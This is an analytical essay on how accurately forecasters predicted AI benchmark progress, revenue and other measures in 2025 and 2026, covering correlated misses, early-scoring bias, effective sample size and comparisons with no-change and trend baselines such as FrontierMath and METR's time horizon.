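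The respondents' timelines were also too similar for a strong test. About four in five of those who gave a date after 2030 expected such machines by 2040. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Lifland's median date around that time was about 2031, on the "late" side of the 2030 cutoff. The survey had few people who expect such machines in 2070 or never, and a comparison with them might have come out differently.

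Everyone also forecast the same five outcomes, a limitation that more respondents would not remove. The significance test allows for differences between people but not for how differently the year could have turned out. Epoch AI changed the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. If the group scores still use the lower number, recalculating them would favor respondents who forecast higher scores, mostly people with short timelines, and could shrink or perhaps reverse the gap between the groups. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

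A person's timeline is also an imperfect measure of their lean toward fast progress. Someone may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as someone who differs from Lifland in this way. A better measure would be how far each respondent's forecasts were above or below the median across all the questions.

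Even with these limits, the comparison weakens the case for treating accurate benchmark forecasts as evidence that human-level machines will arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the research group behind *AI 2027*, notes that the median respondent was about right on benchmarks and expected human-level machines in 2030. It adds that, taken naively, this would mean the world is roughly on track for that date. But people who gave later dates forecast the same benchmarks at least as well, so their accuracy would support their later dates just as much.

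### Three forecasters with short timelines

The results for a few named respondents hint at more than a lean toward fast progress. Three AI Futures Project staff members, Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Compared with other respondents, they did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than the median forecast. Someone who gave a high number for everything would have done badly on public concern.

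They also made the errors we'd expect from people who lean toward fast progress. Vollmer did worst on SWE-Bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected too much progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found similarly mixed results for the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. On the measures the group could quantify, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

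Three people are a small sample, and the project named only staff who had agreed to share their results. Lifland chose the scoring method and judged the outcomes, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

### The announcement in the middle

About three weeks after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and the reported record on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. Of the people on the leaderboard, 138 made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 made theirs after it, so the later group had access to information that the earlier group lacked.

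The early respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath was below 24%, so the progress they expected over a year had already happened by the end of 2024. Epoch AI reports that the early median was about 30 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high. The survey's most accurate benchmark forecast, 40% against an outcome of 40.7%, therefore combined predictions from two groups that had missed in opposite directions. On this question, a lean toward fast progress would have improved forecasts made before the announcement and worsened those made after it.

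Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, answered on December 13, about a week before the announcement. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion, just over half the actual figure, but still finished third overall.

Most early respondents did worse. Kokotajlo ranked 41st overall but 8th among those who had answered before o3, so 33 of the 40 people ahead of him had answered later. Later respondents made up two thirds of the leaderboard but more than four fifths of the people who beat him. Part of what looks like skill in the overall ranking was the advantage of answering later.

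The o3 announcement also complicates the timeline comparison, because it may have led some people to give an earlier date for human-level machines than they would have given a few weeks before. If so, the short-timeline group contained more people who had seen the new results, which should have raised its scores. It did not score better, which could mean that expecting too much progress lowered its scores and offset this advantage. Comparing the two groups separately among people who responded before and after the announcement would test this.

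It would also help to show how many of the questions the lean affected. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave a high number on one question tended to give high numbers on most of the others. A steady lean would produce that pattern, but so would the announcement of o3, by raising later respondents' forecasts on many questions at once.

### How often the ranges were right

Respondents could also give an 80% interval around each forecast, and a little over a third did so on each question.

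| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. On revenue, more than four in ten ranges did not. The same people could therefore look well calibrated on benchmarks and overconfident on revenue. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data for extrapolating trends in AI's real-world effects.

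A wide range can also include the result when the central forecast is poor. The median for OSWorld was about 13 points too low, but most of the ranges were wide enough to include the result. The median for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high, yet that question had the best coverage of all.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because every range on a question is scored against the same outcome. If 111 well-calibrated people had all given the same range for revenue, the share containing the outcome would have been either 0% or 100%. A figure of 57.7% therefore reflects how much the respondents disagreed as well as how overconfident they were. The survey had only two questions with numerical answers about AI's effects outside benchmarks, and on one of them, public concern, a larger share of ranges contained the outcome than on Cybench. The low figure for revenue may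 be due more to an exceptional year for AI companies than to a general weakness in forecasts of real-world effects.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026. Its questions cover all of 2026, so it has no final scores yet. One is how quickly the length of the software tasks that AI can complete is doubling. A Manifold prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, resolves based on the doubling time as of December 31.

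Early signs suggest that 2026 will be less evenly balanced than 2025. In January, Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Cotra reviewed them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, both on the easier list. From the harder list, it had arguably produced mathematics good enough for a top journal but was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that AI was managing tasks 30–50% faster than expected.

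So a forecaster who overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025 underestimated AI progress in 2026. Cotra warns that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI, so the list may overstate the general pace. But Todd reports a FrontierMath score of 94% by September, which also suggests that progress was faster than forecast.

If the other questions in the second survey turn out similarly, people with short timelines will probably score better than people with longer ones, even though much the same outlook gave them no advantage in 2025. Beating the median in both years would be stronger evidence of skill than winning in one of them.

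## Forecasts for 2026 that missed for one shared reason

By October 2026, AI had already passed many of the levels forecasters had expected it to reach by the end of the year. Todd, who had made some of those forecasts, scored 18 months of predictions and blamed much of the error on one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. When the answers to many questions depend on the same uncertainty, the results provide much less evidence about forecasting skill than the same number of independent results would.

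### The panel

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be inclined to consult. They include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many numerical questions, panelists give a median, the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range around it.

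The experts disagreed a good deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. A quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another by 2040, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

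But Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. If detailed technical knowledge had driven the forecasts, the computer scientists' should have differed from the economists'. A general view of how fast AI was moving, which people in any field could hold, explains the similarity better.

### Forecasts and results

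The forecasts covered FrontierMath (the mathematics benchmark from the 2025 survey) and the hard programming tasks in LiveCodeBench Pro. The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that the best model completes 80% of the time.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Median expert: 75% by 2030; public: 50% by 2030; Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
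| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030; Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

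Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener who assumed six to 18 months would have done well.

This ranking is Todd's own reading of a handful of questions and isn't based on a common score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's organisers wrote that they were excited to identify the most accurate forecasters, but they do not appear to have published a formal accuracy report by early December 2026.

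The LiveCodeBench Pro result also rests on only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. The median expert's 14% amounts to two solved problems, and 53% to eight. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem but three different ones between them, so the top score understated what AI could already do.

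Forecasts about research mathematics missed by the most. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, part of the same series as Katja Grace's earlier surveys. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the equations of fluid flow. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models solved a second, the Riemann hypothesis, on November 20.

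Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy." Schmidt was right, but we can't tell from one correct forecast whether he had insight into mathematics or expected fast progress in general.

### The speed-up in 2024

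The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterward. METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, according to Epoch AI. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and for those three, a slower straight line followed by a faster one predicted best.

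The cause is less certain. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models such as o3. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But the faster pace on the index began about five months before that release. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, which makes it hard to tell how large the speed-up was. The measures aren't fully separate either, since AI companies train their models on mathematics and coding tasks like those in the tests. A change in training could raise every measure by more than it raised general ability.

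In early 2025, a forecaster had less than a year of data on the faster trend. The index would gain 16 points over the next two years at the old pace and 30 at the new one. A forecast halfway between them, like many of Todd's, would be a gain of 23. That forecast would be 7 points too low if the faster trend continued and 7 points too high if the slower one returned. Either way, the error would affect every question that depended on the general pace.

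Forecasting the midpoint was still sensible for someone who thought the two trends equally likely. Its squared error is 49 whichever trend holds, while forecasting one of the trends gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 196 the other half, for an average of 98. But in a contest covering only one such period, someone who leaned toward the trend that held will always rank above someone who correctly judged the two equally likely and forecast the midpoint.

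The groups' time-horizon forecasts depended directly on the pace of progress. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began in April 2026. By the end of the year, it had to double about every seven months to reach the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, or about every four months to reach Todd's forecast of six.

The trend explains only part of the miss. Seven points on the index is about six months of progress at the faster pace, but FrontierMath scores ran more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast. Todd names two further mistakes: giving too little weight to further acceleration and misreading low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing can be much closer to solved than it looks. Both mistakes would also skew forecasts on many benchmark questions in the same direction, so they don't make the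 misses any more independent.

### Why twenty questions can count as two

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones.

Suppose two forecasters answer n questions, and on each we record how much better the first one scored. Let v be the variance of that lead on a single question, and r the correlation between the leads on any two questions. The variance of the total has n terms equal to v, one for each question, and n(n − 1) terms equal to rv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average lead:

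v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent questions, the variance of the average would be v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Questions | Effective number if r = 0.1 | Effective number if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of questions never exceeds 1/r, however many the organisers add. In the earlier example where one coin toss decided between a fast period and a slow one, the ten events had a correlation r of 0.36, so they counted as only 2.4 independent events.

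Adding questions from a different period provides far more evidence than adding questions from the same one. If each year's questions share a cause that is unrelated to the other year's, 20 questions from each of two years count as 3.8 independent questions, while 40 from a single year count as fewer than two.

The loss also depends on how the two forecasters differ, as a formula in MacKay's article helps to show. If one forecaster gives an event probability a and another gives it b, the first one's lead in Brier score is

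(a − b)(2X − a − b)

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Only the part 2X(a − b) depends on the outcome. If a is higher than b on every question, a period of fast progress raises the lead on all of them together. If a is higher on half of the questions and lower on the rest, the same period raises some leads and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels. A shared cause therefore does the most damage when the forecasters differ in lean. It does much less when they differ over which events are more likely.

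The panel can benefit from this because many of its questions depend on more than the pace of research. It has asked what share of new hires at large technology companies will have little experience, how much AI companies will be worth per employee, and how much capacity large data centres will have. Fast progress on benchmarks wouldn't push all the answers in the same direction.

### The four AI questions of 2022 again

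MacKay's limit on chance variation, which suggested that Group F's lead over Group S might be luck, follows from the same formula. The variance of X is at most 1/4, so the variance of the lead on one question is at most (a − b)². Over N independent questions, the standard deviation of the average lead is therefore at most the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, divided by √N.

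On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts and the superforecasters typically differed by 0.16. Dividing that by √4 gives a limit of 0.081. The experts' lead in Brier score was about 0.24, or 2.9 standard deviations, which would usually be strong evidence of a real difference.

But all four questions depended on how fast language models and their successors improved. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, so that either all four events happened or none did, the limit would be the average gap between the probabilities, 0.149. The experts' lead would then be only 1.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 2.0, at the usual cutoff.

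Even 1.6 makes the result look more surprising than it was, because a bell curve fits poorly when every outcome depends on one event. In that case, the experts could only win by 0.24, if progress was fast, or lose by 0.06, if it was slow. If the chance of fast progress was 21%, the two groups had equal expected scores, but the experts would still have won by 0.24 about one time in five. If the four events had been independent, each with a 21% chance, all four would have happened about one time in 500.

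Election forecasters have the same problem and fewer chances to resolve it. The political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that it may take decades, or much longer, to learn from results how reliable forecasts of US presidential elections are. Each state has its own result, but polls that understate a candidate's support in one state often do so in others. If state results had a correlation of 0.5, all 50 would count as about two independent questions. By MacKay's calculation, a forecaster whose probabilities are ten points off still has a 16% chance of beating a perfect rival after 100 independent questions. At two per election, 100 questions would take about 200 years.

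AI forecasters get new results often, since companies break benchmark records every few months. But records broken during the same burst of progress share its cause, so how long forecasters must wait for independent evidence depends on how often the pace of progress changes.

### Scoring before the deadline

The date of Todd's scoring creates a further problem. Because a benchmark record can't fall, a forecast of 32% by the end of December is proved too low as soon as a model scores higher, but a forecast of 97% isn't proved too high until the year ends. Suppose someone makes 20 forecasts for December, and ten will turn out too low and ten too high. If records have passed six of the low ones by October, a scorer who counts only settled cases that month will find six forecasts that were too low and none that were too high.

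*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that scoring forecasts before all their deadlines have passed can make even a perfect forecaster look biased. Lehmann simulated 100,000 events, each with its own deadline, and a forecaster who knew the exact chance that each would happen in time. He checked the results at ten dates. At every date except the last, the events with known outcomes had happened more often than the forecaster predicted, because an event that happens early is resolved immediately, while one that hasn't happened stays open until its deadline.

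The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann collected 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had settled by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, including one that asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

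Lehmann proposes leaving out every question whose deadline falls after the scoring date, even if its answer is known. In October 2026, that would remove most of the table above. It would keep AI-assisted work, where forecasters predicted slower change than occurred, and the effects on economic output and employment to date, where Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little.

A better remedy, if organisers can still choose how to ask, is to collect a probability for each year, so that a scorer can check the probabilities for years that have passed. The AI Futures Project instead compared the actual pace of progress with the pace its *AI 2027* scenario implied. This comparison can show, before a prediction's deadline, that the forecaster expected progress to be too fast.

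Scoring forecasts early makes company leaders look more accurate. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and it is too early to show that most of those predictions were too fast. Todd's finding that leaders were only slightly too optimistic therefore rests on their shorter-range claims. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high, but in October the outcome was still unknown.

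The bias also affects two results from earlier years, one of which is the 2022 tournament's question about Olympiad gold. If no system had won gold by mid-2025, the question would still have been open, and the organisers would not have included it in the 38 they scored. Without it, the experts' lead over the superforecasters is based on three questions. That lead is 2.6 standard deviations if the questions are independent and 1.5 if they are perfectly correlated.

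Alexander's scoring of the 2022 researcher survey has the same weakness. All nine milestones that had happened by 2023 came sooner than the median researcher expected, but a milestone expected in 2030 could only be scored by then if it came early. The number of milestones that happened is more informative than the fact that they were all early. Even if the researchers had given each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of happening by then, only about three should have happened.

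However, a forecast that events have already overtaken is a miss even when it is scored early. AI systems passed the median expert's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 before the year began, and they passed the median for FrontierMath in 2030 about four years early. Both will still count as misses when the panel's forecasts for 2026 come due, but the number of forecasts found to have predicted too much progress may change.

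### Surprises in the same direction

People who expected fast progress can reasonably reply that correlated misses, though weak evidence about who has skill, are strong evidence about the pace of AI. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the shared cause explains half of the variation in any single result, but 95% of the variation in the average of all 20, because the separate causes mostly cancel. So when results on nearly every benchmark exceed the forecasts, forecasters should conclude that the general pace was faster than they thought. Anyone who still expected the pre-2024 pace in late 2026 would have much less excuse than someone who hedged in early 2025.

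It is harder to say whether forecasters should expect to be surprised again. Three sets of benchmark forecasts badly underestimated progress: Hypermind's 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU, the 2022 tournament on all three of its benchmarks, and the panel on mathematics and coding. If each set had been equally likely to miss in either direction, the chance of all three being too low would have been one in eight. That is some evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate progress on benchmarks, though far less than dozens of separate misses would seem to provide. The 2025 survey weakens that evidence a little, since its median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right and some of its other medians were too high.

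The forecasters have also come to expect a larger impact from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance, where level 7 is a technology of the decade and level 8 is a technology of the century. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose almost twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

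By then, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on some questions. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Their time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was also slightly higher than the experts', an exception to Todd's ranking of the groups.

On an earlier question about AI forecasting, their own field, superforecasters expected the fastest progress of any group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) covers their predictions about a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with a superforecaster baseline from 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Some superforecasters gave reasons specific to the benchmark. They said that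 it has many questions about weather, sports and financial data, which suit machines, and that so many AI systems take it that one could beat the baseline by luck.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems had probably matched the baseline by July 2026, so the superforecasters' date looks closest. This is only one question, and a general lean toward fast progress would have produced the same ranking. But the superforecasters had leaned toward slow progress on most of the panel's earlier questions, and here they had specific reasons to expect AI to do well. If they keep expecting faster progress, their accuracy in 2025 will be a poor guide to their accuracy in 2027, even if their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones hasn't changed.

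## Trend extrapolation as the standard to beat

The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, sooner than the experts or the public did. Linear extrapolation seems to have been more accurate than all three groups. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate the gap would close in roughly 15 months, and the institute projected parity in late 2026. AI had probably reached parity by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

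The line's 95% interval was wide, running from December 2025 to January 2028, and the panel may have had less data when it answered. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how well they would do on newer questions. Still, a straight line has no understanding of AI, and if a fixed rule predicts as well as a group of people, the group hasn't shown any judgment beyond the rule. Statisticians call such a rule a null model, or a baseline.

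### Two simple rules

In a *no-change forecast*, the next value equals the latest one. If the record on a test is 40%, the forecast for next year is 40%. A *trend forecast* adds the change implied by past growth, so if the record rose by ten points last year, the forecast is 50%. For a yes-or-no question about whether something will change, the no-change forecast is a 0% chance that it will.

A *skill score* compares a forecaster's error with the baseline's:

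skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

The error can be a Brier score or the distance between a forecast and the outcome. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecaster did as well as the baseline, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse.

Whether a group shows any skill can depend on the baseline. In the Good Judgment Project, about 20% of the questions ended in a change from the status quo. Giving every change a 0% chance would have scored 0.20, and giving every change a 20% chance would have scored 0.16. Untrained individuals scored 0.19, so their skill is 0.05 against the no-change rule and −0.19 against the 20% rule. Superforecasters scored 0.08, so their skill is 0.60 against the no-change rule and 0.50 against the 20% rule. The 20% rule is a slightly unfair baseline, though, because nobody knew that figure until the questions had closed.

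A skill score can't change who ranks first on a given set of questions, because it divides everyone's error by the same number. In the ten-event contest, when eight events happened, Group F gave every event 70% and still beat Group D, which could sort the events. Measured against a rule that gives every event 50%, F's skill is 0.32 and D's is 0.12. Against a rule that gives every event 70%, F's skill is exactly zero, so its win required no judgment about individual events. But D's skill is then −0.29, so this baseline shows F's lean but not D's ability to sort the events.

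### The algorithms in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in its 2022 tournament with an algorithm that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The participants' median forecasts did better, but there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat the trend algorithm.

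Questions about unlikely events help explain why the algorithms did so well. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 unrelated events, each with a 2% chance of happening. There is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case the no-change rule gets a perfect Brier score and no human can do better than tie. A forecaster who knew the exact chances and answered 2% every time would lose. Over a very large number of such questions she would win, but only by an average score of 0.0196 to 0.0200. (A logarithmic score would punish the rule far more, since it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% when the event happens.)

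The rules do well on slow-moving quantities for a different reason. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Unless the amount had fallen since 2022, a no-change forecast would have missed by at most 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median missed by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million. Both groups had reasons to expect growth, but any growth they predicted made their forecasts less accurate.

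A fixed rule also adds no random error to its forecasts. Satopää and colleagues estimated that untrained forecasters in the Good Judgment Project picked up about a third of the relevant evidence. Those forecasters still did worse than a rule that used no evidence about individual questions, because their random error outweighed what they knew. So when individuals do worse than an algorithm but their median does not, as happened with the no-change rule in 2022, the individuals probably knew something that the algorithm left out.

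A no-change rule should have done much worse on the AI questions. Scores on all three benchmarks rose further than either group expected, and the rule would have given AI almost no chance of Olympiad gold. But applying the rule requires looking up the current record, which some participants apparently hadn't done. A participant who hadn't heard about Minerva's 50.3% on MATH, and relied on the previous year's crowd forecast of 31% for 2024, would have done worse than the no-change rule even though progress on the test was fast.

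### No change as a standard for AI

The 2025 AI Digest survey allows a direct test on AI questions because the organisers published a starting level for each quantity. The table compares the median forecast with a rule that predicts no change from that level. Errors are in percentage points, except for revenue and RE-Bench, which has its own scale.

| Question | No-change error | Median forecast's error | Skill score |
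|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 38.7 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld | 48.1 | 12.6 | 0.74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 25.9 | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Cybench | 47 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Revenue | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion | 0.44 |
| Public concern | 0.175 | 1.375 | −6.9 |

The respondents did much better than the no-change rule on every benchmark and much worse on public concern, which barely moved. The benchmark results are weaker evidence of skill than they look, because someone with a lean toward fast progress and no other knowledge could earn a positive skill score on all five. On Cybench, for example, the record rose by 47 points, so any forecast of a rise between zero and 94 points would have beaten a forecast of no change.

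The skill score also depends on the date of the starting level. Epoch AI gives the SWE-Bench Verified record as 55% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and 71.7% afterward. Starting from the higher figure reduces the error of a no-change forecast to 9.2 points and the median forecast's skill from 0.73 to 0.23.

A trend is usually a tougher standard when scores are rising, but people sometimes beat it. A straight line would have predicted a record of 85% on MATH for June 2023, which was about 15 points too high. Against that line, Hypermind's crowd has a skill of 0.64 and Steinhardt has 0.78. Hypermind's success may have come from a lean toward slow progress, since its forecast for MMLU that year was 14 points too low. Whenever a trend line overshoots, anyone who habitually expects slower progress will seem to have predicted the slowdown well.

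### FrontierMath from two starting points

Defining "the trend" is harder than it sounds. The record on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024 and rose to 24% within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3. It stood at 40.7% at the end of 2025, and Todd gives 94% for September 2026. An analyst who wanted a baseline for that September on the last day of 2025, nine months ahead, could add three quarters of the past year's change. Her baseline would depend on whether she took the year to have begun at 2% or at 24%.

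She also has to choose a scale. A straight line in percentage points will eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this, and they also give proper weight to small gains near zero, which Todd's early forecasts did not. On this scale, 2% is −3.89, 24% is −1.15 and 40.7% is −0.38. The prediction for September is

−0.38 + 0.75 × (−0.38 + 3.89) = 2.26, or 91%, starting from 2%

−0.38 + 0.75 × (−0.38 + 1.15) = 0.20, or 55%, starting from 24%

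The last column of the table gives the skill score of an imaginary forecaster who said 80%, which was 14 points too low.

| Rule | Prediction for September 2026 | Points below the outcome | Skill of a forecast of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.7% | 53 | 0.74 |
| Straight line from 24% | 53% | 41 | 0.66 |
| Log-odds from 24% | 55% | 39 | 0.64 |
| Straight line from 2% | 70% | 24 | 0.42 |
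| Log-odds from 2% | 91% | 3 | −3.1 |

The same forecast looks skilled when compared with four of these rules and very poor when compared with the last. Moving the start of the window by a few weeks changes the log-odds prediction by 36 points, because o3 accounted for almost four fifths of the rise from 2% to 40.7% when measured in log-odds.

There is a reasonable case for either starting point. One model's jump within a few weeks is weak evidence about a normal year, which favors starting at 24%. But AI records often move in jumps, so a window that leaves out the largest one will understate how fast they rise. Later results didn't settle the question. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the 2025 survey had predicted in May of that year that the record would clearly exceed 50% by December, and later attributed the overestimate partly to giving o3's jump too much weight. However, a forecast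 for September 2026 that treated the jump as normal would have been almost exactly right.

### A series built from different tests

The FrontierMath scores don't all measure the same thing. The 24% is OpenAI's result for o3, while Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured the 40.7%. One difference, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, is that OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. Epoch AI's best score for o3 is about 18.7%. Starting the log-odds trend from that score raises its prediction for September from 55% to 61%.

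The gap can be much wider. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* cites o3-mini, a smaller model. OpenAI reported that it scored over 32% with access to a programming tool, while Epoch AI's test, run with its own software, gave 11%. In log-odds, that difference is larger than the record's entire rise from 24% to 40.7%.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably right. The repairs released that June, listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), corrected 123 problems in the main part of the test and removed five.

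A model can rarely get credit for a problem whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that a third of the marks were unobtainable at every date before the repair. The true scores would then have been about 3% in late 2024, 36% after o3 and 61% at the end of 2025. With these scores, the log-odds trend from the o3 score predicts 77% for September 2026 instead of 55%, and the straight line from the earliest score predicts 105%. This adjustment is crude because the errors may not have been spread evenly across the versions, but it shows that faulty problems could have distorted the baseline by more than 20 points.

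Flaws in the benchmark may also have misled forecasters who tried to be careful. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* found that all the models Epoch had run, taken together, had solved 57% of the problems at least once. It estimated that this share would level off below 70% with repeated runs. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to expect the trend to slow, but part of that ceiling was probably due to the test rather than the models.

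Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the record on the old version of the benchmark reached 50% in 2026. By July, two newer models had scored 87% and 89% on the corrected version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath*. Better models and a better test both contributed to the increase, and the two records alone can't show how much came from each. Joining old scores to new ones in a single trend would therefore count the test's correction as AI progress. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI has retested some older models on the new version, so a scorer can now build a consistent series.

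### The length of tasks AI can do

METR's time horizon has no ceiling, so it avoids some of these problems. It has grown roughly exponentially, and analysts therefore describe the trend by its doubling time. The prediction after t months is

current horizon × 2^(t / doubling time)

The estimated doubling time depends on the period used to fit the trend. The 40% speed-up of October 2024 would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Fitting the trend to data from before and after the speed-up would give a figure in between.

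The starting point matters even more. The record length for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 1.5 hours when the 2026 panel survey opened in April, and 3.1 hours by the end of May. The table gives the predicted horizon at the end of 2026 for each combination.

| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every five months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, eight months before year-end | 3.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
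| 3.1 hours, seven months before year-end | 6.2 hours | 8.2 hours |

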